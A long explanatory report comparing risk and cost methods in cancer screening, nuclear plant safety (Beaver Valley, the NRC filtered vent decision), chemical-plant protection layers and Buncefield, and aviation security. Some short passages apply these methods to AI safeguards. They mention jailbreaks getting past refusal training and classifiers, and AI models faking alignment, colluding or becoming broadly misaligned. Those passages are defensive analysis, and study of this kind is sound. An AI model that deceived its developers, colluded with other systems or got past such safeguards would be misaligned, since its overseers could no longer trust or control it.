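|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | 5.5 | $30,206 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | 0.458 | $22,527 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | 0.038 | $17,934 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | 0.003 | $15,038 | $2,267 | $4.7 million |
| 6 | 0.0003 | $12,494 | $2,441 | $47.1 million |

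The 1975 article put the average cost of a six-test programme at $2,451 per cancer found, and the marginal cost of the sixth test at $47 million per additional cancer. The average spreads the whole cost over 72 cancers, although the first test finds 66 of them. The sixth test costs only $1.25 a person, but nearly 38 million people would have to go through the programme for it to find one cancer that the first five had missed. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society reduced the number of tests it recommended after the article came out.

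A screening programme can also have an acceptable average cost per life-year when a better option exists. *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* (Graves, McKinnon and colleagues, 2005) re-examined an Australian study that had reported only average ratios and had endorsed several kinds of bowel screening. Under one set of the study's assumptions, a colonoscopy every ten years would cost A$265 million and save 5,970 years of life, or about A$44,000 per life-year, well below the study's ceiling of about A$65,000. But an X-ray of the bowel every five years would cost less, at A$248 million, and save more years of life, at 6,023, so the colonoscopy programme is the wrong choice despite its acceptable average.

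The $47 million figure has held up less well than the principle. Brown and Burrows (1990) subtitled their paper *The sixth stool guaiac test* "$47 Million that never was", and at least two of the assumptions behind the figure look weak.

One is the sensitivity of 11 in 12, which probably comes from David Greegor, an Ohio doctor who promoted the test. According to Eddy, Greegor described 12 patients with silent colon cancer in 1971, a very small sample, and 11 of them had tested positive. Greegor also recommended two samples a day for three days, so the 11 positives may be the combined result of all six tests. If six independent tests together find 11 cancers in 12, each finds only about 34%. The sixth test would then add about three cancers per 10,000 people, at roughly $4,000 each, compared with an average of about $2,700 for all six tests. Marginal cost would still exceed average cost,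 but by about half rather than by a factor of 19,000.

The other weak assumption is that repeated tests miss cancers independently, and correcting it makes repetition look worse. Some cancers never bleed, so no number of stool tests will find them. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results* cites a study in which 184 patients with bowel cancer took a test on three consecutive days, and 125 were positive on the first. If every cancer had the same chance of bleeding on any day, about 6 patients should have had three negatives. Seventeen did, which best fits 8% of the cancers never bleeding. In a simulation of yearly screening with a test that detects 30% of cancers, screening cuts deaths from bowel cancer by 21% if the misses are random, but by only 11% if the test misses the same cancers every time. With a sensitivity of 80%, the reduction hardly changes (25% against 23%), because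 there are fewer misses to repeat.

Neuhauser and Lewicki also counted each cancer found as a life saved, which skips from level 2 of the hierarchy to level 5. The simulation assumes that half of patients would survive without screening and that early detection saves half of the rest. Under these assumptions, screening saves one life for every four cancers it detects, so each cost per life is four times the cost per cancer.

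### Evaluations of AI models

Most published results of AI evaluations belong to the lower levels of the hierarchy. OpenAI's figure for how often a model goes beyond its authorised target, for example, is closer to a blood-pressure reading than to a diagnosis. Doctors can work out a scan's sensitivity because a biopsy or later follow-up shows who had cancer. AI developers have no large collection of models known to be dangerous in real use, so they cannot check how many such models an evaluation would catch. They do sometimes disclose whether a result changed what they did, which is level 4. SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, led OpenAI to update the model. The update's effect on harm, which is level 5, is much less clear, because the model already refused the same requests when its full safeguards were on.

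If a company will release its model on the same day, to the same users and with the same safeguards whatever an evaluation shows, the evaluation averts no harm through the release, however accurate it is. It may still inform someone else, such as a regulator or customer, or support an argument that the model is safe, but its value then depends on what those who see the result would do differently. Before paying for an evaluation, a company can write down which score would delay the release and what it would do in the meantime. Repeated evaluations need the same check. If six evaluations use similar prompts, the sixth is as likely as the first to miss a dangerous ability that such prompts do not bring out.

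## Ranking safety improvements at the Beaver Valley nuclear plant

The American lung-cancer trial could measure the benefit of scans because hundreds of its participants died of the disease. Nobody can test reactor safety improvements this way, because meltdowns are so rare that a plant could run for its whole life without one, whether or not it had the improvement. Nuclear engineers therefore calculate the benefit from a model. They use the same model for hardware, training, inspections and written procedures, which are about as varied as the AI company's four options.

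### From a first fault to a dose of radiation

The model is a probabilistic risk assessment, a method also used in some later models of AI risk. It traces chains of events from a first fault to harm and gives each step a probability. Engineers list initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each happens. They then draw an event tree for each, with a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail.

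Suppose the grid fails once in 50 years. Two emergency diesel generators should then start, but both fail in 0.09% of cases. The seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water then lose their own cooling, and they leak in 20% of cases. In half of those cases, the crew cannot restore power before the leak uncovers the reactor's core. This sequence of failures damages the core 0.02 × 0.0009 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0000018 times a year, or about twice in a million years.

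The 0.09% comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the faults that could cause it. If a generator fails to start 2% of the time and stops too early 1% of the time, either fault makes it unavailable, so the engineer adds them and gets 3%. The system fails only if both generators fail, so the engineer multiplies 3% by 3% to get 0.09%. That step assumes the generators fail independently, although one flood could stop both.

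The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the branches that end in severe damage to the fuel. The operator of Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, calculated it when applying to renew the plant's licences. The figures below are for Unit 1 and come from Beaver Valley Power Station's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMAs)*. Dividing an event's contribution to the core damage frequency by the event's own frequency gives the chance that it leads to core damage.

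| Initiating event | Times a year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown of the reactor | 0.75 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.22 |
| Loss of one of the two emergency power supplies | 0.018 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.66 |
| Loss of all cooling water from the river | 0.0000013 | 1 in 5 | 0.27 |
| Very large leak of reactor coolant | 0.00000027 | certain | 0.27 |

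A shutdown that happens most years and a leak expected once in nearly four million years contribute similar amounts to the risk of core damage. Faults inside the plant, including these four, add up to about 4 core-damage accidents per million years. Fires and earthquakes bring the total to about 19, so they account for roughly four-fifths of it.

A thick containment building surrounds the reactor, so core damage does not always hurt the public. The second stage of the assessment estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and the third estimates where it goes and whom it reaches. For the third stage, Beaver Valley's analysts used five years of local weather data, the expected population and an assumed evacuation speed. They expressed the result in person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. If 1,000 people receive one rem each, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem.

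If the containment stays intact, the dose is about 800 person-rem and damage outside the plant costs about $7,000. In the worst release category, the dose is 8.2 million person-rem and the damage costs $48 billion. Two accidents that each count as one damaged core can therefore differ ten-thousandfold in dose.

To find the weak points of a plant, engineers calculate the risk reduction worth of each component:

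**risk reduction worth = core damage frequency now ÷ core damage frequency if the component never failed**

At Unit 1, the highest value for faults inside the plant was 1.15, for a hand-operated valve that might close when it should be open. A valve that never did so would lower the core damage frequency from faults inside the plant by 1 − 1/1.15, or 13%. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on the benefit of improving a component. Beaver Valley's analysts looked for improvements to every component with a value above 1.005, which corresponds to a reduction of about 0.5%. But the ratio leaves out cost and the benefit of anything that works after the core has melted.

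### Turning the dose into dollars

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires a plant seeking renewal to compare the costs and benefits of measures against severe accidents. According to the NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance*, a plant that has already done this need only report significant new information when it applies again. The analysis adds up four kinds of loss that an improvement would avert, and subtracts its cost:

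**net value = public dose + off-site property damage + workers' dose + on-site losses − cost of the improvement**

Each loss is an expected yearly amount in dollars, added up over the 20 years of the new licence. Analysts discount later years at 7%, so a loss of $1 a year for 20 years is worth (1 − e^(−0.07 × 20)) ÷ 0.07 = $10.76 today. A dose averted in the twentieth year counts about a quarter as much as one averted now.

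The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005), a guide from the industry's trade association, works through an example of an imaginary plant with a core damage frequency of once in a million years.

| Expected loss | Calculation | Value over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Public dose | 9 person-rem a year × $2,000 × 10.76 | $193,680 |
| Off-site property | $21,000 a year × 10.76 | $225,960 |
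| Workers' dose | 23,300 person-rem per accident, mostly during the cleanup | $381 |
| Cleanup and replacement power | $20.44 billion ÷ 1,000,000 | $20,440 |
| Total | | $440,461 |

The total covers only faults inside the plant. The guide doubles it to allow for fires, earthquakes and other outside hazards, which gives $880,922. This is the maximum benefit, the value of removing all the risk, so an improvement that costs more than this cannot pay for itself.

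The $2,000 per person-rem puts a price on the cancer risk from radiation. The NRC derived it in 1995 by multiplying $3 million, the value it then placed on a life, by a 0.073% chance of harm per person-rem, and rounding to the nearest thousand. NRC (2022) raised the figure to $5,200, based on a $9 million life and a 0.058% chance of a fatal cancer. With the new price and everything else unchanged, the imaginary plant's maximum benefit rises to about $1.5 million. Some improvements that used to fail the test would now pass, even though the reactor is no more dangerous than before.

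For Beaver Valley Unit 1, the summary of the analysis gives the value of eliminating all core-damage risk as $5,120,856 over 20 years. The detailed breakdown adds up to slightly more, $5,129,572. About 68% of the value comes from damage to property outside the plant, 24% from the public's radiation dose, and most of the rest from the plant's own losses. The ranking therefore depends more on property damage than on health. If the public's dose were valued at $5,200 per person-rem, it would make up 45% of a total of about $7.1 million.

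### Hardware, training, inspection and procedures

The Beaver Valley analysts started with a list of nearly 190 possible improvements. They dropped those that did not apply, were already in place or were plainly too expensive, and reran the model for the rest. The table shows six of the results.

| Improvement | Kind | Fall in core damage frequency | Fall in off-site dose | Benefit over 20 years | Cost |
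|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cooling supply for the pump seals | Hardware | 28.87% | 24.74% | $1,303,000 | over $4 million |
| Earthquake-resistant walls for the battery rooms | Hardware | 15.46% | 26.43% | $1,302,000 | $300,000 |
| Filtered vent for the containment | Hardware | 0% | 26.57% | $1,239,000 | $9 million |
| Crew more reliable at cooling electrical equipment with portable fans | Training | 1.04% | 1.89% | $93,400 | more than the benefit |
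| Inspection of every steam-generator tube at each refuelling | Inspection | 0% | 0.46% | $31,500 | over $3 million |
| Instructions, and a device, for closing off a ruptured steam generator | Procedure | 0% | 0.46% | $31,500 | $50,000 |

The ranking of the first three depends on the measure. The seal cooling reduces core damage frequency by far the most, while the filtered vent doesn't reduce it, because a vent operates only after the accident has begun. The vent reduces public dose slightly more than the other two. Measured in dollars, the benefits of the seal cooling and the walls are nearly equal, and the vent's is slightly smaller. The walls have the highest benefit per dollar spent, at about $4.30, compared with less than 33 cents for the seal cooling and 14 cents for the vent.

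Whether to rank by core damage or by dose depends partly on whose losses count. A damaged core causes the plant's owner large losses even if nothing escapes, while the neighbours' losses depend on how much radioactive material gets out. The dollar figure includes both. The vent averts about $50,000 more in off-site losses than the seal cooling does, but the seal cooling also averts 28.87% of the on-site losses, or about $115,000, which puts it slightly ahead overall.

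These figures show the benefit of eliminating a whole type of failure, rather than what each measure would achieve. The last two rows are identical because the analysts deleted all tube ruptures from the model in both cases. They did not estimate how many ruptures an inspection would prevent, or how well a crew would follow new instructions. For the filtered vent, they removed every containment failure caused by excess pressure. They did the same for a second water-spray system for the containment, so it also came out at $1,239,000.

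This shortcut saves work when rejecting bad options. If an improvement costs more than the benefit of a perfect version, it will also cost more than the benefit of a realistic one. But the shared figure of $31,500 is not evidence that the inspection and the procedure are equally effective. To rank them, someone would have to estimate how much of the benefit of a perfect version each one delivers.

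The evidence was weakest for training. The analysts modeled it by cutting the chance of each human error to a third, a factor that Beaver Valley Power Station acknowledges was arbitrary. They knew of no change to training or procedures that would achieve this reduction, and rejected all such options. The $93,400 shows how much the fans matter to the plant's safety, but the model did not estimate how much a better course would improve the crew's performance.

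The cost estimates were also rough. A panel of the plant's senior staff judged many of them, and some were standard minimums of $15,000 for a procedure change and $100,000 for new hardware. An operator has a reason to estimate costs on the high side, since it pays for the improvements. Five improvements qualified as potentially worth their cost, including the battery-room walls and the procedure for a ruptured steam generator. The procedure qualified only because the analysts also considered a pessimistic case with about twice the core damage frequency, which raises its benefit from $31,500 to about $64,000.

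### The same battery rack at two reactors

Another of the five was a stronger rack for the batteries that support a backup diesel generator, so that the generator would still work after an earthquake. The rack would cost $300,000 and serve both of the plant's reactors. Its benefit was $525,000 at Unit 1 and $3,800 at Unit 2.

The generator can power an additional pump that supplies cooling water at Unit 1, but it runs very little equipment at Unit 2. One piece of steelwork, in the same earthquake, is thus worth nearly 140 times as much to one reactor as to its neighbour. A new gas turbine generator shows the opposite pattern. It would be worth $400,000 at Unit 1 and $1,495,000 at Unit 2, which has no such pump to fall back on when the power fails. (At more than $7 million, the turbine was too expensive even for both together.)

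The difference comes from the baseline, as it did for the monitor that was worth less once an access control was running. The battery rack, the seal cooling and the battery-room walls therefore have no fixed value. Before using Beaver Valley's ranking, another operator would have to check that the rest of its plant was the same.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

Beaver Valley rejected a filtered vent without a public dispute, but whether to install such vents became controversial after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. The Fukushima crew had struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment. An engineer quoted in Power Magazine blamed the delay for the hydrogen explosions that followed. The NRC had to decide what to require of 31 American boiling-water reactors, a different type from Beaver Valley's.

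The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, published in November 2012, compared two upgrades. One was a vent strong enough to work after the core had melted, at about $2 million per reactor. The other added a filter to catch radioactive material, at about $15 million. Neither would make core damage less likely, so NRC staff could not use the agency's usual screening test, which relies on core damage frequency. They then made estimates in terms of radiation dose and dollars.

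Without a new vent, the expected public dose was an estimated 10.2 person-rem per reactor each year. A filtered vent that opened automatically lowered it to 2.0 if the gas came from the wetwell, where it first bubbles through a pool of water. An unfiltered vent from the drywell, which bypasses the pool, raised the dose to 54.5 if the crew opened it by hand and to 73.5 if it opened automatically. The staff assumed that a manual vent would fail to open 30% of the time and an automatic one 0.1% of the time. A more reliable drywell vent therefore increased the expected dose, and ranking the designs by reliability would have favored the most harmful one.

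The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* gives the costs and benefits of the best design of each kind, in millions of dollars per reactor.

| | Unfiltered vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Cost, including operation | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| Net benefit | −1.25 | −14.8 |
| Net benefit if core damage is ten times as frequent | 5.7 | −2.7 |
| The same, with $4,000 per person-rem | 7.4 | 0.4 |

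The filtered vent is worth its cost only in the last row, and even there the vent alone is the better choice. Most of the benefit comes from the vent, which costs $2 million without the filter. Like the sixth stool test, the filter adds too little benefit to justify its extra cost. It adds about $0.56 million of benefit for about $14 million under the staff's main assumptions, and about $7 million of benefit for the same cost under the most favourable ones.

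The staff recommended the filters anyway. They listed eleven factors outside the calculation and gave each option up to three arrows for each factor. The filtered vent got three arrows for defence in depth, which means keeping several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one. It also got three each for uncertainty, emergency planning and the practice of other countries. According to a passage quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*, the measurable benefits alone did not justify the filters, but they did in combination with factors like these.

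On 19 March 2013, the NRC commissioners approved the stronger vents without requiring filters. Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, said in *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013) that a majority of the commissioners had disregarded the staff's recommendation. Many people saw the decision as a victory for the industry, although the NRC also began work on a separate rule about retaining radioactive material. The commissioners told the staff to ask for guidance on when such outside factors may count.

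The second study assumed the stronger vents were already in place, so it counted only the benefit a filter would add to them. The staff found that the accidents they modelled posed no risk of early death to people near the plant, partly because the radiation would escape late enough for people to leave first. *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Kearney, 2017) reports that the commissioners ended work on the rule in August 2015.

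Some of the staff's eleven factors identified real gaps in the calculation. The Fukushima accident damaged several reactors at once, while the calculation valued a vent one reactor at a time and counted losses only within 50 miles. Other factors overlapped with the calculation. The staff gave the filter two arrows for external events, though these already made up 80% of the assumed core damage frequency. Because nobody had set a dollar value for an arrow, the staff could have used the arrows to justify a filter at $15 million or at $150 million.

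The argument for the filters would have been clearer if it had stated how wrong the calculation had to be, because people could then debate whether an error of that size was plausible. The filter's additional benefit covers its additional cost if the true risk is about 25 times the estimate. If the whole error were in the core damage frequency, the 31 reactors would have an accident about every 65 years instead of every 1,600. If each accident also caused larger losses than estimated, the error in the frequency could be smaller.

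### Missing accidents, crews and software

The most basic criticism of these assessments is that they include only the accidents analysts thought of and kept in the model. Beaver Valley's analysts left out tornadoes, external floods and accidents at nearby facilities because they estimated that each would damage the core less than once in a million years. That cutoff is about 5% of the plant's total estimated core damage frequency, so a few omitted hazards just below it could add up to a noticeable share. The larger danger is that an estimate used to exclude a hazard may be wrong, and once the hazard is excluded, no improvement gets credit for protecting against it. The model also leaves out saboteurs, who would look for whatever the analysts had missed.

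Human error is hard to quantify because crews seldom face severe accidents. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that the industry has little experience of what crews do after a fire, and that the calculated core damage frequency depends heavily on what they do. Analysts usually make pessimistic guesses. This is prudent when checking whether a plant is safe enough, but it distorts a ranking of safety improvements by inflating the value of those that protect against the events the analysts guessed about.

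Software fits the method even less well. Records from many similar valves show how often valves wear out, but a program fails when it meets a situation that its designers handled wrongly. Every copy will fail in the same way, so past running time is a poor guide to new conditions. The Beaver Valley analysts avoided this problem when they considered a digital system to protect against large pipe breaks. They assumed that all such breaks would disappear, and the benefit still came to only $10,700, against a cost of more than $100,000, so they never had to estimate how often the software would fail. They would have needed that estimate if the benefit had exceeded the cost.

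Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can concede that its absolute figures are unreliable and still use it to compare options, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. Beaver Valley's pessimistic case doubled all the benefits, but the seal cooling and the filtered vent still cost much more than they were worth. Discounting at 3% instead of 7% didn't change any decision either.

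This defence fails where the errors are uneven, and the Nuclear Energy Institute warns that they often are. Fire models tend to overstate how often fires start and how far they spread, and they account for little of the effect of sprinklers and fire crews, so their results can't be compared directly with the more realistic estimates for faults inside the plant. One of Beaver Valley's five successful improvements was a set of fire barriers, with an estimated benefit of $133,000 and a cost of $80,000. If the model overstated the fire risk by more than about two-thirds, the barriers would not be worth their cost. The battery-room walls would still be worth theirs even if the true benefit were only a quarter of the estimate.

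## Chemical plants' credits for independent safeguards

Beaver Valley's engineers needed a model of the whole plant to estimate the safety value of a single battery rack. Chemical companies often use a shorter method, layers of protection analysis, which follows one accident scenario at a time and rates every safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. The same measure can cover safeguards as different as alarms, operators, relief valves and automatic shutdowns because each either stops a given accident or fails to.

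Several companies developed the method separately in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety drew their versions together in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). According to the book, people had often argued about how many safeguards were enough, and occasionally "the loudness or persistence of an individual" settled the matter. One company later found that the analysis greatly shortened its list of safety-critical equipment, which had grown because staff kept adding items to be on the safe side.

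### One scenario, three layers

Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails once every 20 years. Pressure then rises, and the vessel bursts and kills five people unless one of three safeguards prevents it.

| Event or layer | Probability of failure on demand | How often the accident gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | | Once in 20 years |
| Operator responds to a pressure alarm | 0.1 | Once in 200 years |
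| Automatic shutdown | 0.1 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Once in 200,000 years |

The residual frequency is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year, or five in a million. A fuller analysis might also multiply by the chance that anyone is nearby.

The company then compares this figure with a tolerable level. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), by a British group of regulators, companies and trade unions, gives one set of limits. If a scenario would kill between two and ten people, a frequency below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between one in a million and one in 10,000 a year, the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The burst vessel falls in this middle band. If it killed 11 or more people, the broadly acceptable limit would be ten times stricter.

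A better shutdown system, with a failure probability of 0.01, would bring the frequency down to one in two million. Making the relief valve ten times more reliable or cooling failures ten times rarer would have the same effect, so the company can choose whichever costs least. The comparison holds only within this scenario, since a better relief valve does not reduce the risk from a leaking pipe elsewhere.

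The numbers in the table are standard credits, which analysts use when they have no better data. The 2001 book gives 0.01 for a relief valve and 0.1 for an ordinary control system, according to a page of it corrected by AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. On the same page, figures for relief valves from the literature and industry run from 0.1 to 0.00001, so 0.01 is a conventional choice from a wide range. If the valve in the example actually fails one time in ten, the vessel bursts once in 20,000 years instead of once in 200,000.

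IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems, limits the credit a company can claim for an alarm that runs through its ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. The company must also assume that this control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if its own records show a lower rate. One reason is that staff may check small changes to such a system less strictly than they would for a dedicated safety system. The credit therefore depends partly on how a company looks after a device.

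### Which safeguards count

GE's *LOPA workflow*, a guide to industrial software, requires a safeguard to be independent, specific, dependable and auditable before it gets any credit. A safeguard is specific if it prevents the accident being considered. A bund, the wall around a storage tank, can keep spilled petrol out of a river but cannot stop the petrol's vapour from exploding, so it may count as a safeguard against river pollution but not against an explosion.

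Independence means that neither the cause of the accident nor the failure of another layer disables the safeguard. If a tank overflows because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that reads the same gauge earns no credit. Two alarms that rely on the same operator to close the same valve count as one layer. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives an alarm that is available at least 90% of the time as an example of dependability. Auditability means that the company can test the safeguard and record the results. The test might be a routine inspection for a valve or an emergency exercise for a crew.

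A layer must also include a means of detecting the danger, deciding what to do and acting in time. A gas detector that only sets off a siren is an incomplete layer. It can make things worse, because staff who go looking for the leak may walk into the vapour.

General training fails these rules. It does not detect a particular rise in pressure or close a particular valve, and its benefit is already included in the 0.1 for the operator, so a separate credit would count it twice. Most inspections fail for a similar reason. The 0.01 for a relief valve applies only if the valve is adequately inspected and maintained, so an inspector who finds a corroded valve is doing work that the figure already includes. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks of a fuel tank. Regular checks during filling can earn credit if they follow a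 formal procedure and staff have the time and the means to stop an overflow.

A safeguard without a credit of its own can still reduce risk substantially. If the relief valve would fail one time in ten without inspections and one time in a hundred with them, the inspections prevent nine out of ten of the bursts that would otherwise happen when the other two layers fail. To rank inspections against new hardware, the company would have to estimate that difference, because the standard credits do not include it.

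### When layers fail together

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards together, such as a power cut or a mistake that one technician repeats on every valve. A simple way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the share of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause. If two layers each fail with probability q, then approximately:

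**chance that both fail = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²**

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If two layers each fail one time in ten and half of those failures are shared, both fail together 5.25% of the time (0.05 + 0.0025), compared with 1% if the failures were independent. The table adds a third layer of the same kind, on the assumption that a shared cause defeats all three.

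| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When half of the failures are shared, the third layer adds almost no protection, and adding more layers would never bring the total below 5%. Removing the shared cause would reduce the total far more.

The simplest form of layers of protection analysis leaves out β and treats safeguards as either independent or not. If two safeguards share a sensor, a valve or an operator, they count as one layer, with a 10% chance of failure in this example. This overstates the risk when only half of the failures are shared. But an analyst who misses the connection will count two layers and calculate a 1% chance that both fail, less than a fifth of the true figure.

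### The overflow at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, with petrol. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the underlying causes, describes what happened. At 3.05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while the tank went on filling. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the reading never rose to the levels that triggered them. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves and raised a final alarm, but it was inoperable. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded shortly after 6 a.m., probably ignited by a spark from a water pump that started when someone raised the fire alarm. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

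On paper, the tank had four alarms and an automatic shutdown. Under the entry rules, it had at most one layer, the switch, because the other three alarms depended on the gauge whose failure began the accident. The supervisors' screen also had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it, so the periodic tests meant to keep the switch dependable could leave it disabled.

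The gauge and the switch were different devices, and a check for shared components could easily have passed them as independent. But they relied on the same people. One contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's managers oversaw neither properly. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year, but these faults did not appear in the defects log. Not every sticking gauge leads to an overflow, but an analyst who used the standard's minimum of one dangerous failure in 11 years would have badly misjudged this tank.

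The bunds failed too. Fire destroyed the sealant in their joints, and fuel and firefighting foam leaked out and reached the groundwater. This is another kind of dependence, in which the accident damages the layer that should contain it.

After the accident, companies that stored fuel sent their own analyses to the regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Some split the cause of an overflow into several errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were independent, which could make overflows look unrealistically rare. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption. The reviewers had only the documents and could not check the sites, but they found that several companies had assumed independence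 without showing it, even though the companies had good reason to be careful about it.

### Would AI safeguards count?

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon may have to get past an access control, the model's training to refuse and a classifier that monitors the exchange. Each can detect a dangerous request and block it, so each has the form of a layer. Training a model changes the safeguard itself, unlike staff training, which earns no credit. An evaluation is more like an inspection because it doesn't block anything, but it can justify the credit for a refusal or a classifier.

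The independence requirement is harder to meet. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far it holds among seven techniques for making AI systems safe by training or design. They listed seven conditions that could make such techniques fail, then used the literature and their own reasoning to judge which conditions each technique was exposed to.

Three of the conditions concern the model. It may pretend from early in its training to share its developers' goals, behave well in training but badly in new situations, or develop "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to many kinds of bad behaviour. The others are very large or sudden gains in ability, collusion between AI systems, tasks about as hard to judge as to perform, and an expense or loss of performance that developers will not accept.

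| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours those they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates outputs against written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
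| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, and a new AI learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to add to current models, but five conditions could defeat all of them. A developer that uses all three may therefore have closer to one layer of protection than three. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary, because only one condition, bad behaviour in new situations, threatens both. Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining them, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few of these weaknesses, but both could cost so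 much that developers never install them, which is a different sort of failure from a valve that sticks.

These counts are not probabilities. A technique with one likely weakness may be worse than a technique with five unlikely ones, and two techniques exposed to the same condition need not both fail when it occurs, so β cannot be calculated from the table. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. The paper's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, but consider them promising additions because these methods work so differently from the techniques analysed.

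For safeguards against misuse, a developer could measure some of the overlap directly. Suppose it tries 1,000 jailbreaks on a model trained to resist them, with the classifier off, and 100 succeed. It then tries the same jailbreaks on a model without that training, with the classifier on, and 100 succeed again. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 10 jailbreaks should get past both together. If half of the failures have a shared cause, about 52 should. The result would apply only to jailbreaks like those tested, and the test could miss a weakness in how one team maintains both safeguards, like the one at Buncefield.

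## Cockpit doors and air marshals against attackers who adapt

The gauge at Buncefield stuck by accident, whereas terrorists choose when and where to strike. They may choose differently once they see what a government has protected, so a safeguard can work exactly as designed and still prevent less harm than its failure rate suggests.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. To prevent a repeat, airlines fitted cockpit doors strong enough to keep intruders out, and the government paid for armed air marshals to travel among the passengers. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compared the two measures by their cost per life saved.

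### Fifty lives a year or five

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the security added since 2001, terrorists would repeat 9/11 every ten years, which gives a baseline of 300 deaths a year. They credited intelligence work, airport screening and other checks before boarding with removing half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, so each was credited with 16.67% of the total risk. But marshals travel on few flights, so Stewart and Mueller assumed a 10% chance that any would be on a hijacked plane, and cut their share to 1.67%.

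**cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × baseline deaths a year)**

| | Hardened cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Deaths averted a year | 50 | 5 |
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

The marshals' cost includes about $195 million in revenue that airlines lose by giving them free seats, mostly in first class. American regulators typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors easily meet that standard and the marshals do not.

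The shares are assumptions. The figure of 16.67% is just a third of a half, and nobody has measured how many hijackings a door would stop. Stewart and Mueller suspected that passengers deserved a larger share than either the doors or the marshals. Passenger resistance costs nothing, and on 9/11 itself, people on the fourth plane overpowered their hijackers after hearing about the other attacks.

### Changing the assumptions

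The rate of attacks is the most uncertain input. Hijackers had killed nobody within the United States in the years before 2001, so the baseline could be close to zero.

| One attack like 9/11 every | Baseline deaths a year | Doors, per life saved | Marshals, per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 30 | $8 million | $1.8 billion |
| 10 years | 300 | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Year | 3,000 | $80,000 | $18 million |

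The marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved in every row, because the baseline attack rate cancels out when one cost per life is divided by the other. The attack rate does affect whether each measure is worth buying. At a limit of $10 million per life, the doors are worth their cost if they guard against at least one such attack every 125 years, while the marshals are worth theirs only if they guard against nearly two a year.

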